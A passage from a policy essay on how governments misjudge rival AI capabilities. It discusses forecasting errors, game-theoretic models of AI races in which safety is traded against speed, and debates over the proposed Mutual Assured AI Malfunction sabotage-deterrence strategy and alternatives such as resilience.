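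Todd's results are a strong objection to the idea that people generally exaggerate AI. They do not show whether governments exaggerate their rivals, because he compared forecasts with the best models in the world, not with China's. A government can overrate a rival and underrate the technology at the same time. Suppose American analysts forecast scores on a difficult test a year ahead:

| | Forecast | Actual score |
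|---|---|---|
| Best American model | 40 | 90 |
| Best Chinese model | 40 | 70 |
| American lead | 0 | 20 |

These analysts overrated China's position in the race, expecting a tie when the United States was well ahead. They also underestimated the capabilities of Chinese models by 30 points. Officials relying on these estimates would have seen too much reason to race faster and too little urgency in protecting power stations from hackers.

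AI forecasters who have just learned that their forecasts were too low could overcorrect and forecast too high, especially if progress slows. American missile forecasters seem to have done this after their low forecasts of the 1960s.

### Hidden capability in models of a race

Secrecy may cause bad estimates, but it does not always make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a mathematical model to examine how competitors' knowledge of one another affects a race.

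Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working safely and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone.

A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 4, the largest possible gap in capability between teams is four times what a team can gain by abandoning all precautions.

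The table shows the results of the model's formulas for two teams, assuming each chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the other does.

| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
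| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when the teams do not know their own capabilities, because neither can tell whether cutting corners would help. When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks, so the danger is greatest if both are weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners if its rival is close behind. If skill matters a lot, a close race is more likely than a race between two weak teams, so making capabilities public increases the risk compared with each team knowing only its own. But when skill matters less and enmity is lower, as in the last row, making them public reduces the risk.

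Additional competitors usually increase the risk of disaster. With µ at 2 and e at 1, the risk in a fully public race is 67% with five teams, compared with 42% with two.

The model assumes that teams make no systematic mistakes about one another, so it shows the effects of ignorance but not of threat inflation. Its formula for a public race can still show what an overestimate might do. When e is 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk of disaster. If the leader overestimates its rival and thinks it is only 0.2 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%.

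Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to a two-state version of this race. In their model, the state with the higher score, k₁, does not always win. Its chance of winning is

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

where k₂ is the other state's score and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20.

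More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a state gains more by sacrificing safety. Decisiveness also determines whether information about a rival makes the race safer. Such information can calm a state if it reveals a large gap, or make it reckless if the gap is small. In the model's main simulation, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher.

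Emery-Xu and colleagues use the race for the atomic bomb to show how decisiveness can grow. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what to build, and work became faster and more secret. An overestimate of Germany's chances of building a bomb also contributed. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail to make one.

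Their use of the missile gap is less convincing. They suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous build-up by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. But the United States learned the truth in 1961 and kept building anyway, going from about 40 intercontinental missiles that year to more than 1,000 by 1965. The example also involves building too many missiles, whereas their model is about cutting corners on safety.

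For AI, the danger of better information depends on how close the countries are and how much a small lead matters. If Washington learned that China was six weeks behind instead of six months, and both governments thought that the first to reach superintelligence would dominate the other, the news could make both more reckless. If the true gap was two years, openness could let the leader slow down.

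Kreps and Brundage disagree about which danger is greater. Kreps thinks the main threat is the long period of uncertainty before AGI, because states may misjudge one another. Kreps also thinks a faster, more open race could be more stable. Brundage thinks the problem is speed, because it makes companies and countries neglect safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results support openness while the path to AGI remains unclear, but support it less near the end of a close race.

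It is also unclear whether fear of a disaster would restrain the competitors. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states generally become more careful as the expected cost of a disaster rises. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of when competitors deploy a technology, finds that they can race however terrible the shared disaster would be if the winner gains a large enough advantage. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a laggard with low capability waits to use the technology until it catches up with the leader. These results all depend on what governments believe about the winner's advantage or the gap between competitors, so exaggerating either could make a race more dangerous.

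### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Some proposed strategies require governments to estimate a rival's AI capabilities fairly accurately. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could escalate from covert interference to cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres.

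A government that threatens sabotage has to judge how close a rival is to building superintelligence, which nobody has built before, whereas one that threatens nuclear retaliation needs to know only that someone has attacked it. Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm 90% of the time if it is and 10% of the time if it is not. Only about 16% of their alarms would be correct. To make an alarm more likely to be right than wrong, they would have to cut the false alarm rate from 10% to below about 1.8%.

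In Arnold's example of how such an alarm might start, China buys a large number of advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and American officials mistake this for a rush to superintelligence and sabotage the project. He also worries about the opposite error, in which an important discovery goes unnoticed until it is too late. Each side might attack early because it expected the other to.

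Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but answer that this is true of any race to superintelligence. Without their proposal, states would still worry about a rival's progress, and might respond more rashly because they would have no agreed warnings and limits. The proposal therefore includes increasingly severe responses, starting with a mild one that would do less harm if the alarm turned out to be false.

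The clearest limit Hendrycks and Khoja propose is a ban on large numbers of AI systems developing their successors without human help. David Abecassis, a critic of the proposal, argued that this process could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months or years. Even if they are right, automated research is among the hardest activities to observe from outside. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to judge how much faster the company's models were improving.

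Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that if a rival rejects demands for transparency and protects its projects against sabotage, other states will have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions. This argument repeats a mistake analysts made about Iraq. A country that has heard threats against its data centres has reason to protect them whether or not it is close to superintelligence, so the protection would be weak evidence of what is inside them.

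Other critics doubt that the threat would work. According to Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a country loses about as much by stopping its programme as by having a rival sabotage it, so it has little reason to stop. The reply also answers an objection from Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and his co-author Oscar Delaney. They question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are only months apart. If they are right, governments would be risking a war to prevent something unlikely.

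Inspections could improve the estimates. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking the location of chips and using AI to help inspect data centres. But civilian and military AI often run on the same machines, so the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think inspectors would have to see too many military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as separate hardware or watermarks, that would let outsiders recognise military AI. A state that wanted to hide a programme would have a reason to ignore those standards.

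Governments could also depend less on the estimate. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes making the American AI industry and the systems around it harder to disrupt. Resilience costs money, and it might not be enough against a rival with superintelligence. But a government can prepare to withstand an attack without knowing whether its rival is two months ahead or a year behind, and a false alarm would not lead it to attack anyone.
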